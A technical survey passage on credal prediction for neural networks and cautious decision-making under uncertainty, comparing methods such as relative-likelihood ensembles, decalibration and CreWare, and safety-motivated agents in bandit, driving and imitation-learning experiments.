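Threshold updating needs no prior over weights. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) keep every model whose likelihood on the training data is at least α times that of the best model. They illustrate this with a fair coin that lands heads in six of ten tosses. The best-fitting chance of heads is 0.6, and α = 0.9 keeps values from about 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes the true value of 0.5. Lowering α to 0.8 widens the range enough to include it.

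To apply the rule to neural networks, the method first trains one network as well as possible and treats it as the best model. It then trains the others, stopping each when its likelihood reaches a target. With α = 0.8 and five networks, the four besides the best have targets of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Networks trained in the usual way tend to end up close together. To counter this, each network starts with almost all its probability on one class, and different networks start with different classes. The credal set therefore begins close to complete ignorance and narrows during training.

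In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) apply the same threshold to a single trained network. For each class, they add a constant to that class's score on every training example, and find the lowest and highest constants that keep the likelihood at least α times its original value. Adding these constants to the class's score for a new image gives its lower and upper probabilities. For K classes, the method solves 2K small optimisation problems, which they prove are convex and therefore easy to solve reliably.

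The method needs only the scores, so it also works with models that researchers cannot retrain, such as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. When the original training data are unavailable, Hofman and colleagues calculate the likelihood on labelled examples of the new task.

However, the constants are the same for every image. If a network had given heads a probability of 0.6 for each of the ten tosses, α = 0.9 would allow constants from about −0.29 to 0.30. The interval for a new case would then be 0.43–0.57 if the network gave a probability of 0.5, and 0.87–0.92 if it gave 0.9. Each interval depends only on the network's probability for that case, so an unfamiliar image gets a narrow set if the network is confidently wrong about it. In one of their examples, the medical model BiomedCLIP misclassified a melanoma with high confidence, and the credal set around its answer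 showed little uncertainty.

### Virtual counts from evidential networks

In credal deep evidential classification, Caprio and colleagues use an ordinary Dirichlet update with counts that a network estimates for each image. Despite its name, the method does not use Dempster-Shafer conditioning, which comes from the theory of belief functions, also known as evidence theory.

The network first turns the image into a short list of numbers. For each class, a density model estimates how common similar lists were among that class's training images. Multiplying this density by the number of training images in the class gives a virtual count. Like the imprecise Dirichlet model, the method adds imaginary cases to these counts, but it uses a single fixed prior of one imaginary case per class. With three classes and virtual counts of 8, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 75%, 17% and 8%.

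The method fits several networks with different designs and takes the convex hull of their predictions as the credal set. In experiments on handwritten digits, Caprio and colleagues used three designs that differed in the function each artificial neuron applies to its input. Because it does not average over weights, their method took less computation to run than a restricted version of credal Bayesian deep learning.

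With a fixed prior, the set can be narrowest where there is least data. If an image is so unusual that all the virtual counts are close to zero, every network gives each of the three classes a probability near 1/3, and the set shrinks almost to a point. The imprecise Dirichlet model, by contrast, would give each class an interval from 0 to 1. The evidential prediction still looks uncertain, but only because it spreads probability evenly over the classes, as for a fair die.

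A variant that needs less computation uses one evidential network and widens its prediction by an amount d. The designer sets d by comparing the variant's results with those of a full credal model on separate data. This limits how much the variant understates risks, on average, compared with the full model. Matching the full model more closely can require longer lists of possible labels.

| Method | How data produce the set | Networks | Forward passes per image | What sets the width |
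| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | Bayes' rule for every prior and likelihood | One per combination | One or more per network | Spread of priors and likelihoods |
| Credal wrapper | Ordinary training from random starts | Usually 5–20 | One per network | No direct control |
| CreDRO | Training on different worst fractions | Usually 5–20 | One per network | Smallest fraction |
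| Relative-likelihood ensemble | Likelihood threshold | Usually 5–20 | One per network | Threshold α |
| Decalibration | Likelihood threshold | 1 | 1 | Threshold α |
| Credal evidential classification | Dirichlet update in each network | 3 in the digit experiments | One per network | Variety of network designs |

### Coverage and detection

A good credal set should contain the true distribution over classes without being too wide. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the set contains that distribution. Researchers estimate the true distribution from data that many people have labelled. Each test image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has about 51 human labels, and each sentence pair in the language data set ChaosNLI has 100. These estimates are still imprecise. If 2% of all people would call an image a dog, there is a 36% chance that none of 51 labellers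 would.

Löhr and colleagues found that lowering α raised coverage but widened the sets. Their ensembles reached high coverage on both data sets and on a small collection of medical scans. The credal wrapper did about as well for its level of coverage, but it offers only one level. Decalibration balanced coverage and set size better than relative-likelihood ensembles did at high coverage on CIFAR-10, and about equally well on ChaosNLI.

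A more common test is whether the sets are wider for unfamiliar images. Researchers train on CIFAR-10, add images from another collection at test time, and rank the images by a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image ranks above a random familiar one, so guessing gets 50%. For the two threshold methods, the table uses the best threshold, α = 1 for both. All the ensembles have 20 networks.

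| Method | Street-view house numbers | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning (reduced) | 90.7% | 88.0% | 85.9% |
| Credal wrapper | 95.7% | 91.6% | 89.0% |
| CreDRO | 97.4% | 92.5% | 91.1% |
| Relative-likelihood ensemble | 94.8% | 91.6% | 88.9% |
| Decalibration (one network) | 89.4% | 86.8% | 84.4% |

Decalibration scores a few points lower than the ensemble methods but takes much less time to train. When Hofman and colleagues compared it with ensembles of ten networks, decalibration took 36 minutes to train, the relative-likelihood ensemble 3.5 hours, the wrapper 5.9 hours and the reduced Bayesian method 8.3 hours. The relative-likelihood ensemble trains faster than the wrapper because of early stopping. In a separate test with five networks, CreDRO took about 5% longer to train than an ordinary ensemble.

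Coverage and detection favour opposite settings of the threshold. These are the detection scores for house numbers:

| Threshold α | Relative-likelihood ensemble | Decalibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 94.8% | 89.4% |
| 0.95 | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| 0.8 | 90.6% | 74.4% |
| 0.6 | 86.2% | 41.5% |
| 0.4 | 73.9% | 30.3% |

A low threshold α admits models that fit less well. Their predictions differ on familiar images too, which makes unfamiliar images harder to detect. At α = 0.4, decalibration usually assigns more uncertainty to familiar images than to unfamiliar ones. Choosing α for its detection score would therefore favour a higher threshold, which tends to produce sets that miss the true distribution more often.

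### Disagreement and training randomness

Wang, Faza and colleagues object that most credal ensembles measure how sensitive training is to random starting weights, which may have little to do with the uncertainty that remains given the data. The threshold results support this objection. In theory, α = 1 keeps only the best-fitting model, so the set should have no width. But detection works best at α = 1, so the useful signal comes from differences between networks that the threshold rule treats as equally good.

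It is reasonable to treat disagreement between networks that fit the data equally well as epistemic uncertainty, because the data cannot distinguish between them. But networks trained from a few random starts may not fairly represent all the models that fit, and Löhr and colleagues found that ordinary training produces networks that cluster together.

CreDRO is a more direct answer, because its networks differ in what they assume about future data. Wang and colleagues tested whether any variation in training would work as well by including a control that gave extra weight to randomly chosen images. They also made 20% of the training labels wrong, because a method that concentrates on high-loss images might learn from mislabelled ones. With five networks, CreDRO scored 88.9% on house numbers, against 83.8% for the random control and 83.7% for the wrapper. Choosing high-loss images therefore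 helped, even with the wrong labels.

The explanation in terms of future data has weaker support. With clean labels, raising the smallest fraction from 50% to 90% lowered the house-number score only from 96.6% to 96.1% and left the CIFAR-100 score at 91.4%. At 90%, no network skips more than about a tenth of each batch, so the assumed difference between training and future images is much smaller. Wang and colleagues regard this stability as a strength because the designer need not choose the fraction carefully. But it also means the score is weak evidence of whether the set reflects the designer's assumption. Some of the gain may come from better networks, since CreDRO also raised ordinary accuracy from 95.7% to 96.4%.

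Repeated training also cannot recover information that the labels have lost. A majority vote can give an example the label "cat" whether the annotators were unanimous or split, and every network then learns from the same label. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, instead train on sets of labels, such as "at least 70% cat". Their network has two outputs, one trained against the least favourable way of assigning the remaining 30% and the other on the most favourable. The uncertainty score is the distance between the two outputs, so it reflects ambiguity in the labels and requires only one network.

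### Measuring the width of a set

The detection tests above measure epistemic uncertainty with entropy, which describes how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. The highest entropy in the credal set represents total uncertainty, and the lowest represents randomness that more data could not remove. The difference between the two represents epistemic uncertainty.

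The gap between the highest and lowest entropy can differ widely for equally wide sets. If the probability of a disease is between 0.4 and 0.6, the gap is 0.03 bits. If it is between 0 and 0.2, the gap is 0.72 bits, about 25 times as much. Löhr and colleagues describe this way of dividing uncertainty as axiomatically justified. In *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) accept the highest entropy as a measure of total uncertainty but argue that the gap is just what remains after a subtraction, with no clear meaning of its own.

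A measure of a credal set's uncertainty should ideally be bounded and continuous, never fall when the set grows, reduce to an ordinary measure when the set has one member, and need only the set's corner points. The highest entropy in the set fails the last requirement because it can lie between the corners. If two networks give a disease probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but an even mixture has 1 bit. Finding the highest entropy therefore requires a search inside the set for every image. In the CreDRO experiments, running five networks on 1,000 images took 1.9 seconds, and calculating the entropies took 116 seconds.

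The lowest entropy fails a different test, because it can fall when the set grows. Suppose a set contains only a 50% chance of disease, which has an entropy of 1 bit. If the designer extends the set to include every probability from 50% to 90%, the lowest entropy drops to 0.47 bits, although the disease is no less random. The generalised Hartley measure, another popular choice, sums over every group of classes, so, like a belief function, it becomes impractical with many classes.

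González-García and colleagues propose using distances instead. In their simplest version, epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set, which gives 0.1 for both of the disease intervals above. Randomness is given as a range, because some distributions in the set can be more random than others.

*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) compares the set's upper and lower probabilities and gives an upper bound that is quick to calculate even with many classes. González-García and colleagues point out that this measure, like belief functions, cannot distinguish credal sets with the same upper and lower probabilities.

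The entropy gap has some practical support, since it never falls when the set grows and it produced all the detection scores above. But a ranking can usefully separate photographs from house numbers even if its values mean little, so those scores do not show whether the gap's values are meaningful.

### From detection to decisions

A wide credal set does not always affect the decision. Suppose a doctor must choose between Alzheimer's disease and another diagnosis, and both errors are equally bad. The probability of Alzheimer's is between 0.55 and 0.95 for one patient and between 0.48 and 0.52 for another. The first set has an entropy gap of 0.71 bits and the second only 0.001, so a system that refers the cases with the largest gaps would refer the first patient. Yet every distribution in the first set favours Alzheimer's, so maximality returns only that diagnosis for the first patient, while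 it returns both diagnoses for the second.

If the doctor should start a risky treatment only when the probability is above 0.8, the situation reverses. Treatment is now justified under some distributions in the first patient's set but not others, and under none in the second patient's set. The sets are the same in both problems, so the doctor cannot use a score that depends only on the set to decide which patient needs another test.

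Detecting unfamiliar images does not require a credal set either. Hofman and colleagues also tested deep deterministic uncertainty, which uses one network and measures how unusual an image's internal representation is. It scored only 87.3% on CIFAR-100, but 97.3% on house numbers and 96.9% on ImageNet, where it beat every credal method in the table by more than five points. Hofman and colleagues note that such a score describes how familiar an image is, and that it is unclear how a decision-maker should use it. A credal set at least provides the probabilities a decision rule needs.

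But few of the tests apply such a rule. To report accuracy, Wang and colleagues average CreDRO's networks and choose the most probable class, as an ordinary ensemble would. Löhr and colleagues' risk-averse method, CreWare, uses a credal set to choose between actions. Caprio and colleagues' evidential classifier can return several labels or abstain. It chooses labels that include the true one with at least a user-specified probability under every distribution in the set.

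Selective classification is closer to a real decision, because the system rejects the most uncertain cases and classifies the rest. Wang and colleagues tested this on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five medical centres. They trained on images from the three centres that used one make of scanner and tested on images from the two that used other makes. CreDRO had the best average accuracy across rejection rates. Credal deep ensembles, an earlier method whose networks predict lower and upper probabilities directly, became less accurate on the remaining images as they rejected more, so they were rejecting many images they would have classified correctly.

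## Bandit and driving experiments on what the agent keeps after seeing data

In a few experiments, an agent has to act on the hypotheses it has kept after seeing data. It may crash if it drops a dangerous hypothesis too early, and it gives up reward if it keeps one too long.

### A threshold applied near each case

The threshold methods for neural networks judge a whole network by its fit to all the training data. CreWare, which Löhr and colleagues published in October 2026, applies the threshold separately to each new case. It uses one trained network, which turns every image into a list of numbers called an embedding. For a new image, the method finds the 200 training images with the closest embeddings and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. The weights of the images in class k add up to an amount of evidence e_k, which works like a count. If e is the total evidence,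 the best local estimate of the probability of class k is p̂_k = e_k/e. CreWare keeps every distribution p that satisfies

Π (p_k / p̂_k)^(e_k) ≥ α,

where the product runs over the classes. Taking logarithms turns this into

Σ p̂_k · ln(p̂_k / p_k) ≤ ln(1/α) / e.

The left-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from the local estimate, so the set is a ball whose size depends on the evidence. Suppose 80% of the evidence near an image favours class A, and α = 0.95. The probability of A ranges from 0.76 to 0.84 if the total evidence is 10, but from 0.31 to 0.99 if it is 0.1 because hardly any training image is similar. Decalibration could give an image with so little evidence a narrow set.

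Löhr and colleagues corrupted blood-cell images with increasing severity. As accuracy fell, CreWare's sets grew substantially, while those of the other credal methods barely grew. CreWare also separated familiar from unfamiliar images better. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, it scored 98.0% on house numbers and 93.1% on CIFAR-100, against 97.2% and 91.8% for the best ensemble of ten networks. With blood cells as the familiar collection and photographs of retinas as the unfamiliar one, it scored 99.5%. No other method scored above 34%, so the others all tended to assign more uncertainty to the blood cells than to the retinas. These tests favour a method that compares each image with the training data directly, but they also show that networks can make similar predictions about images that none of them has learned to classify.

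### From the set to a cautious prediction

CreWare's decision rule combines the credal set with CVaR. It chooses the prediction that minimises

max over q in the set of E_q[(loss − v)₊],

so only the part of a loss above v counts. The threshold v is a single number for all cases. Löhr and colleagues choose it on held-out data so that about a fraction τ of the losses exceed it, where τ is the tail fraction in CVaR.

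Suppose a single distribution gives class A probability 0.8 and class B probability 0.2, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, and v = 0.5. The rule predicts 0.61 for A and 0.39 for B. If A is true, the loss is exactly v, so the prediction isn't penalised. If B is true, the loss is 0.93, compared with 1.61 for a prediction of 0.2. With a credal set, the rule makes the same kind of adjustment against the least favourable distribution in the set. The parameters α and τ control different kinds of caution. At α = 1 the rule optimises CVaR under the best estimate, and at τ = 1 it is ordinary maximin over the set.

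Löhr and colleagues tested the whole method on tissue images at five levels of corruption, measuring the average loss in the worst 1%, 5% and 20% of cases (CVaR). At every level, CreWare matched or beat the credal wrapper with the same decision rule and two methods that train a network to minimise CVaR directly. Its mean loss was slightly higher on clean images but lower on badly corrupted ones.

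The width of the set determined this trade-off. With α near 0, the predictions approached a uniform distribution, which kept the tail loss low but made the mean loss very high. With α = 1, the mean loss on clean images was the lowest, but losses rose steeply with corruption because a point estimate cannot reflect that the images have become unfamiliar. The size of CreWare's advantage also depends on the loss function. The logarithmic loss for a confident error has no upper limit, while the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) is at most 2, and the advantage under the Brier score did not grow much with corruption.

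In a simulated clinic, the agent chooses whether to send each patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis costs 20, and admitting a healthy patient costs 8. Some patients with sepsis have unusual symptoms, and the training data include only about six of them. An ordinary agent, which minimised expected cost under the network's own probabilities, had a mean cost of 1.63 overall and 10.2 in the worst 10% of cases (the tail cost). CreWare had a lower tail cost, 6.7, but a higher mean cost, 1.97. CreWare's decision rule also lowered the tail cost when it used point estimates or the wrapper's sets, but it then sent nearly everyone to intensive care, which roughly tripled the mean cost. With 30 of the unusual cases in the training data, the tail costs were 7.4 for the ordinary agent, 6.49 for CreWare and 6.36 for the wrapper, so the local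 set mainly helped while data were scarce.

### A road with no recorded crashes

Löhr and colleagues' driving task separates the effect of the credal set from the effect of the objective's caution. A car crosses a small grid to reach a goal. The direct route takes 8 steps and passes through three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on this route end in a crash. Its expected reward is 20.4, while a 26-step detour always returns 14. The agent plans its whole route from a fixed data set in which each safe cell appears 1,000 times and each hazard cell appears k times, with k varied from 1 to 50.

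The researchers compared three agents. The first maximises expected reward, using the recorded crash rate of each cell as its crash probability. The second uses the same crash rates but maximises the average reward in the worst 10% of drives. The third, the credal agent, has the same objective as the second but keeps, for each cell, every crash probability whose likelihood is at least 0.15 times that of the best-fitting one. The table shows what these agents conclude about a hazard cell with no recorded crashes. Its last column adds an agent that was not in the experiment, an ordinary Bayesian with a uniform prior.

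| Observations, none of them a crash | Chance of such a record | Recorded crash rate | Highest probability in the credal set | Mean from a uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 43% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 12% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The agent that maximises expected reward nearly always takes the direct route. The tail-averaging agent with point estimates avoids that route once the data include enough crashes, because the worst 10% of drives there all end in a crash and average about −12. Until then it estimates the crash probability as zero, so its tail average includes no crashes and it takes the direct route. The credal agent took the detour at every k and never crashed.

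The two tail-averaging agents have the same data, objective and tail fraction, and both plan exactly. They differ only in whether each cell has one crash probability or an interval, and the interval would shrink to the recorded rate if the threshold were 1. The difference in crashes therefore comes from the set. But the agent without a set uses a maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the least cautious way to interpret a short record. With the same tail objective, the Bayesian in the last column would also take the detour in all three rows. The experiment shows that an agent needs some way to represent crashes it has not yet seen, and either a set or a reasonable prior can provide one.

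The credal agent's safer detour earns about 6 units less expected reward per drive than the direct route. If the road were actually safe, the gap would be 18 units per drive, and the agent would need roughly 80 crash-free observations of each hazard cell before it switched to the direct route. Its preference for the detour also depends on having 1,000 observations of each safe cell. Even with that many, the detour has a 4.6% chance of a crash under the worst case in the agent's credal set.

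Löhr and colleagues found the same pattern on a map with 8,126 free cells, where the direct route crossed twelve hazard cells with a 1.2% chance of a crash in each. The credal agent was safe from the first observation, while the agent with point estimates still crossed the hazard cells in 73% of data sets with 90 observations per hazard cell and became safe only at 167.

### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues had their infra-Bayesian agent choose repeatedly between two options, called arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, unlike a safe one, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000.

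The Bayesian agents begin with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps "safe" and "risky" as two hypotheses without weights and maximises its lower expectation over them. Within each hypothesis, it uses the same prior as the Bayesian agents over which arm gives more reward.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
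| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

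The figures imply that each run has 100 pulls and that the trap goes off on 1% of them, so each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 in expected reward. The median infra-Bayesian run in the risky worlds includes only one such pull. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior behaves much like the driver with no recorded crashes. Its results are close to those of an agent that pulls the trapped arm until the catastrophe occurs, which would be within 100 pulls 63% of the time.

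In the mostly safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm on 99 of 100 pulls. It treats frequent rewards as a sign of the trap, so it avoids the arm that gives them and never collects the evidence that could show that arm to be harmless.

This experiment tests how an agent represents its uncertainty about the trap, but provides little evidence about the infra-Bayesian updating rule. Both arms have a lower value under the risky hypothesis than under the safe hypothesis, whatever the agent has seen. A maximin agent that used full Bayesian updating on the same two hypotheses would therefore act as if the world were certainly risky. The greedy Bayesian agent with a 99% prior comes very close to doing this, and its results are identical to those of the infra-Bayesian agent, so carrying forward the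 value of lost branches made no visible difference.

Maximum-likelihood updating would have made a difference. The safe hypothesis gives a payoff of 0 on the first pull a probability of 0.5, and the risky one gives it 0.495, because the trap takes up a little of the probability. After that payoff, an agent that kept only the best-predicting hypothesis would discard the risky one and start looking for the better-paying arm. Threshold updating with ρ = 0.7 would keep both hypotheses. Adding these agents to the trap bandit would properly test the updating rules.

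In another of Aryal and colleagues' problems, an unknown mechanism resets the arms' success probabilities before every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4, and ignores its past rewards because they don't reliably predict the next one. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would pick the same arm.

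### Keeping hypotheses by posterior weight

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent designed for dangers that nobody has described, whereas the agent in the trap bandit was told that a trap might exist. Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with a prior over a very large collection of world models, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit, and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it collects models, from most to least probable, until their combined posterior weight exceeds a cut-off β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models.

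The agent can also let a mentor choose the action. To decide, it draws one world model and one mentor model from its posteriors and calculates the value the mentor would get under them. It defers if its own worst-case value is zero, or if the mentor's value exceeds it by more than a random margin.

The safety argument uses imaginary twins of the true world. For any event E that has never happened, consider a model that matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. No data can separate this twin from the truth before E happens, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays where the prior put it. If the twin's posterior weight is above 1 − β, it must be among the models that the agent keeps. Any plan that starts by causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability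 at least

1 − (1 − β) / w(E),

where w(E) is the twin's prior weight, the agent never causes E for the first time over its whole lifetime. If w(E) is 0.1% and the designer will accept a 5% chance of failure, β has to be at least 99.995%.

The prior affects which twins the agent keeps here, unlike in threshold updating. A twin fits the data exactly as well as the truth does, so a likelihood threshold would keep every twin, however contrived. The agent would then treat every new action as possibly disastrous, including the harmless ones. A cut-off on posterior weight lets the prior exclude contrived twins, but it can also exclude a real danger that is complicated to describe.

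Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. These results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes when β is as high as 99.995%. The agent can also be run only with very simple collections of models, so no experiment accompanies the theorems.

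### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, tested a related cut-off in a guardrail on another agent's actions, using a problem small enough to compute exactly. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If the weights are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the third hypothesis has 0.15/0.95, or about 16%, of that combined weight, so α = 0.2 keeps only the top two hypotheses and α = 0.1 keeps the top three. The guardrail rejects an action if any hypothesis it kept gives the action a probability of harm above a limit C.

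If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis stays in the set at every step. While it is in the set, the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis in the set is at least as high as the true probability. This holds even when the data depend on the agent's earlier actions.

In the experiment, a bandit has ten arms, each with ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features add 1 to an arm's average reward. The 1,024 possible lists are the hypotheses, all equally probable at the start. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, but the bandit explodes and ends the episode if a single reward exceeds a certain level, so seeking reward also risks an explosion. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

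With α close to 0, the guardrail kept many hypotheses and rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the agent died often. Reward rose with α up to a point, but at C = 0.1 it then began to fall because early deaths cut episodes short. For intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like one that averages the probability of harm over the posterior, sometimes doing better on both deaths and reward and sometimes worse on both.

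The theorem supports only small values of α, which make the guardrail more cautious. With 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, a 95% guarantee needs α below 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In practice, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees. That success rate is misleading because, when α was large, it came from safer arms, and guardrails usually underestimated the danger of arms with a true 50% chance of harm.

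The limit C matters as much as the set. A guardrail given the true hypothesis still let the agent die often at C = 0.1, since a 10% risk on each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of death. With a small C, the guardrail that averages over the posterior had no deaths, so in this problem the designer could also prevent deaths by lowering the limit and keeping the ordinary posterior. Bengio and colleagues list a bound on overcaution among their open problems, along with efficient ways to estimate the posterior and to search it for the plausible hypothesis under which harm is most likely.

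### When learning is computationally feasible

All these agents work with a few hypotheses, a small grid or an idealised computer. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, ask when an agent can learn with credal sets in a reasonable time. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every arm. An adversary fixes the true hypothesis at the start, and in each round it may pick any distribution from the set that this hypothesis assigns to the chosen arm. Regret over T rounds is T times the best lower expectation available under the true hypothesis, minus the agent's expected total reward.

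This standard is easier to meet than the trap bandit's, which compares the agent with the best policy for the actual world. An agent that settles for a guaranteed 0.3 per pull can have zero regret by Kosoy and Pathak's definition, even if the other arm was safe and gave 0.7.

They found an efficient algorithm for the case in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball (in any number of dimensions), rewards are linear, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by linear equations. A further condition keeps those equations from only just touching the ball of outcomes. The algorithm scores an arm x by

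min over outcomes y of [r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y)],

where r is the reward and p measures how unlike the past the combination of x and y would be. It plays the arm with the highest score until n·p reaches 1, where n is the number of plays and p is measured at their average outcome. It then adds that average to its record and chooses again. Each such block has regret of at most about λ + n/λ, and there are only about log T blocks, so the total is about λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ to √T makes the regret grow as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. The authors had proved a bound of T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T using their notes.

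The algorithm is optimistic about what it has not seen. A bad outcome unlike anything in its data barely lowers an arm's score, so it tries the arm and finds out, as the driver with point estimates did. This is sound when each mistake does limited harm and the next round starts afresh. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, which is a problem when some errors are permanent. They show that an agent can learn safely and effectively by asking a mentor for help and transferring what it learns between similar states.

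Kosoy and Pathak's problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1), if the arms form a general flat-sided shape, or if the equations may multiply the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis's own parameters together. NP-hard means that no efficient algorithm exists unless a large class of famously difficult problems also has one. For the simplex, the proof encodes the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding the best arm also finds the best split, so it is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis.

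Problems with a short list of arms, like the trap bandit, don't have this difficulty, because existing algorithms for adversarial bandits efficiently achieve √T regret on them. For larger problems, Kosoy and Pathak construct a case in which learning is computationally hard even though finding the best arm under a known hypothesis is easy.

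## Imitation experiments in small worlds with exact planning

In a small world with known transition probabilities, a robot that learns from demonstrations can compute its best policy exactly. If two robots see the same demonstrations and behave differently, the difference must come from how they handle uncertainty about the reward function, because neither makes planning errors. Researchers have used such worlds to compare planning for the worst reward function with planning for the bad tail of a posterior.

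### Planning for the worst reward function

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, assume that the true reward function is a weighted average of several known "basis" functions, with unknown weights. Their algorithm, LPAL, chooses the policy π that maximises

min over i of [Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(demonstrator)],

where Vᵢ is the return under basis function i. The robot's true margin over the demonstrator is a weighted average of these margins, so it is at least as large as the smallest one. Copying the demonstrator makes every margin zero, so the guaranteed margin is never negative, apart from errors in estimating the demonstrator's returns.

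Suppose one basis function gives −1 for each white cell, the other gives −1 for each red cell, and the demonstrator crossed six white cells and no red ones. Without discounting, three possible routes have these margins:

| Route | Margin if only white cells cost | Margin if only red cells cost | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six white cells | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four white cells | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two white cells and one red | +4 | −1 | −1 |

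LPAL may return either of the all-white routes, because they tie when only red cells are penalised. The shorter route is better under every other weighting, but the maximin criterion does not take this into account.

Syed and colleagues saw the effect of such ties in a driving simulator. They trained LPAL on three demonstrators, each of whom excelled at only one of driving fast, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Under randomly chosen reward weights, the demonstrators averaged 6.3–8.3, LPAL's policies averaged 7.3–8.8, and an earlier algorithm with the same worst-case guarantee averaged 8.8–9.8. But LPAL was faster, taking 11 seconds on a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 basis functions, while the fastest version of the earlier algorithm took 19 minutes.

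The basis functions in the example also assume that crossing a cell is never good. A designer who is unsure of this can add the reverse of each function. The four-cell route then has a worst margin of −2, because white cells might be worth visiting, and the robot can guarantee a margin of zero only by matching the demonstrator's average cell counts exactly.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) combined worst-case planning with a posterior in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their robot treats the reward function that its designer wrote for a training environment as evidence of what the designer wanted, and plans for the worst of the reward functions it samples from the resulting posterior. The robot avoided lava that the designer had forgotten to penalise, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

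### Bounds that take likelihood into account

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the worst case is a useful guide to a policy's quality. They measured policy loss, the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return under the true reward function. Their reward functions were weighted sums of features, such as the car's lane, and the weights' absolute values added up to 1.

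The worst-case bound on policy loss puts all the weight on the feature whose count differs most from the demonstrator's. Brown and Niekum instead draw reward functions from the posterior, calculate the policy's loss under each, and take the 95th percentile of those losses (the value at risk). With 2,000 samples, for example, their allowance for sampling error would raise the bound from the 1,900th smallest loss to the 1,916th.

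One experiment tested both bounds on three driving policies after a single demonstration of safe driving. The demonstrator changed lanes at random while avoiding other cars.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | Value-at-risk bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores cars, changes lanes at random | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

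The worst-case bound ranks the only safe policy last, behind one that aims at other cars. A car is always in some lane but seldom in a collision, so a preference for the right lane changes the feature counts more than crashing does. The posterior gives little weight to reward functions that depend only on lanes, because they do not explain why the demonstrator avoided cars.

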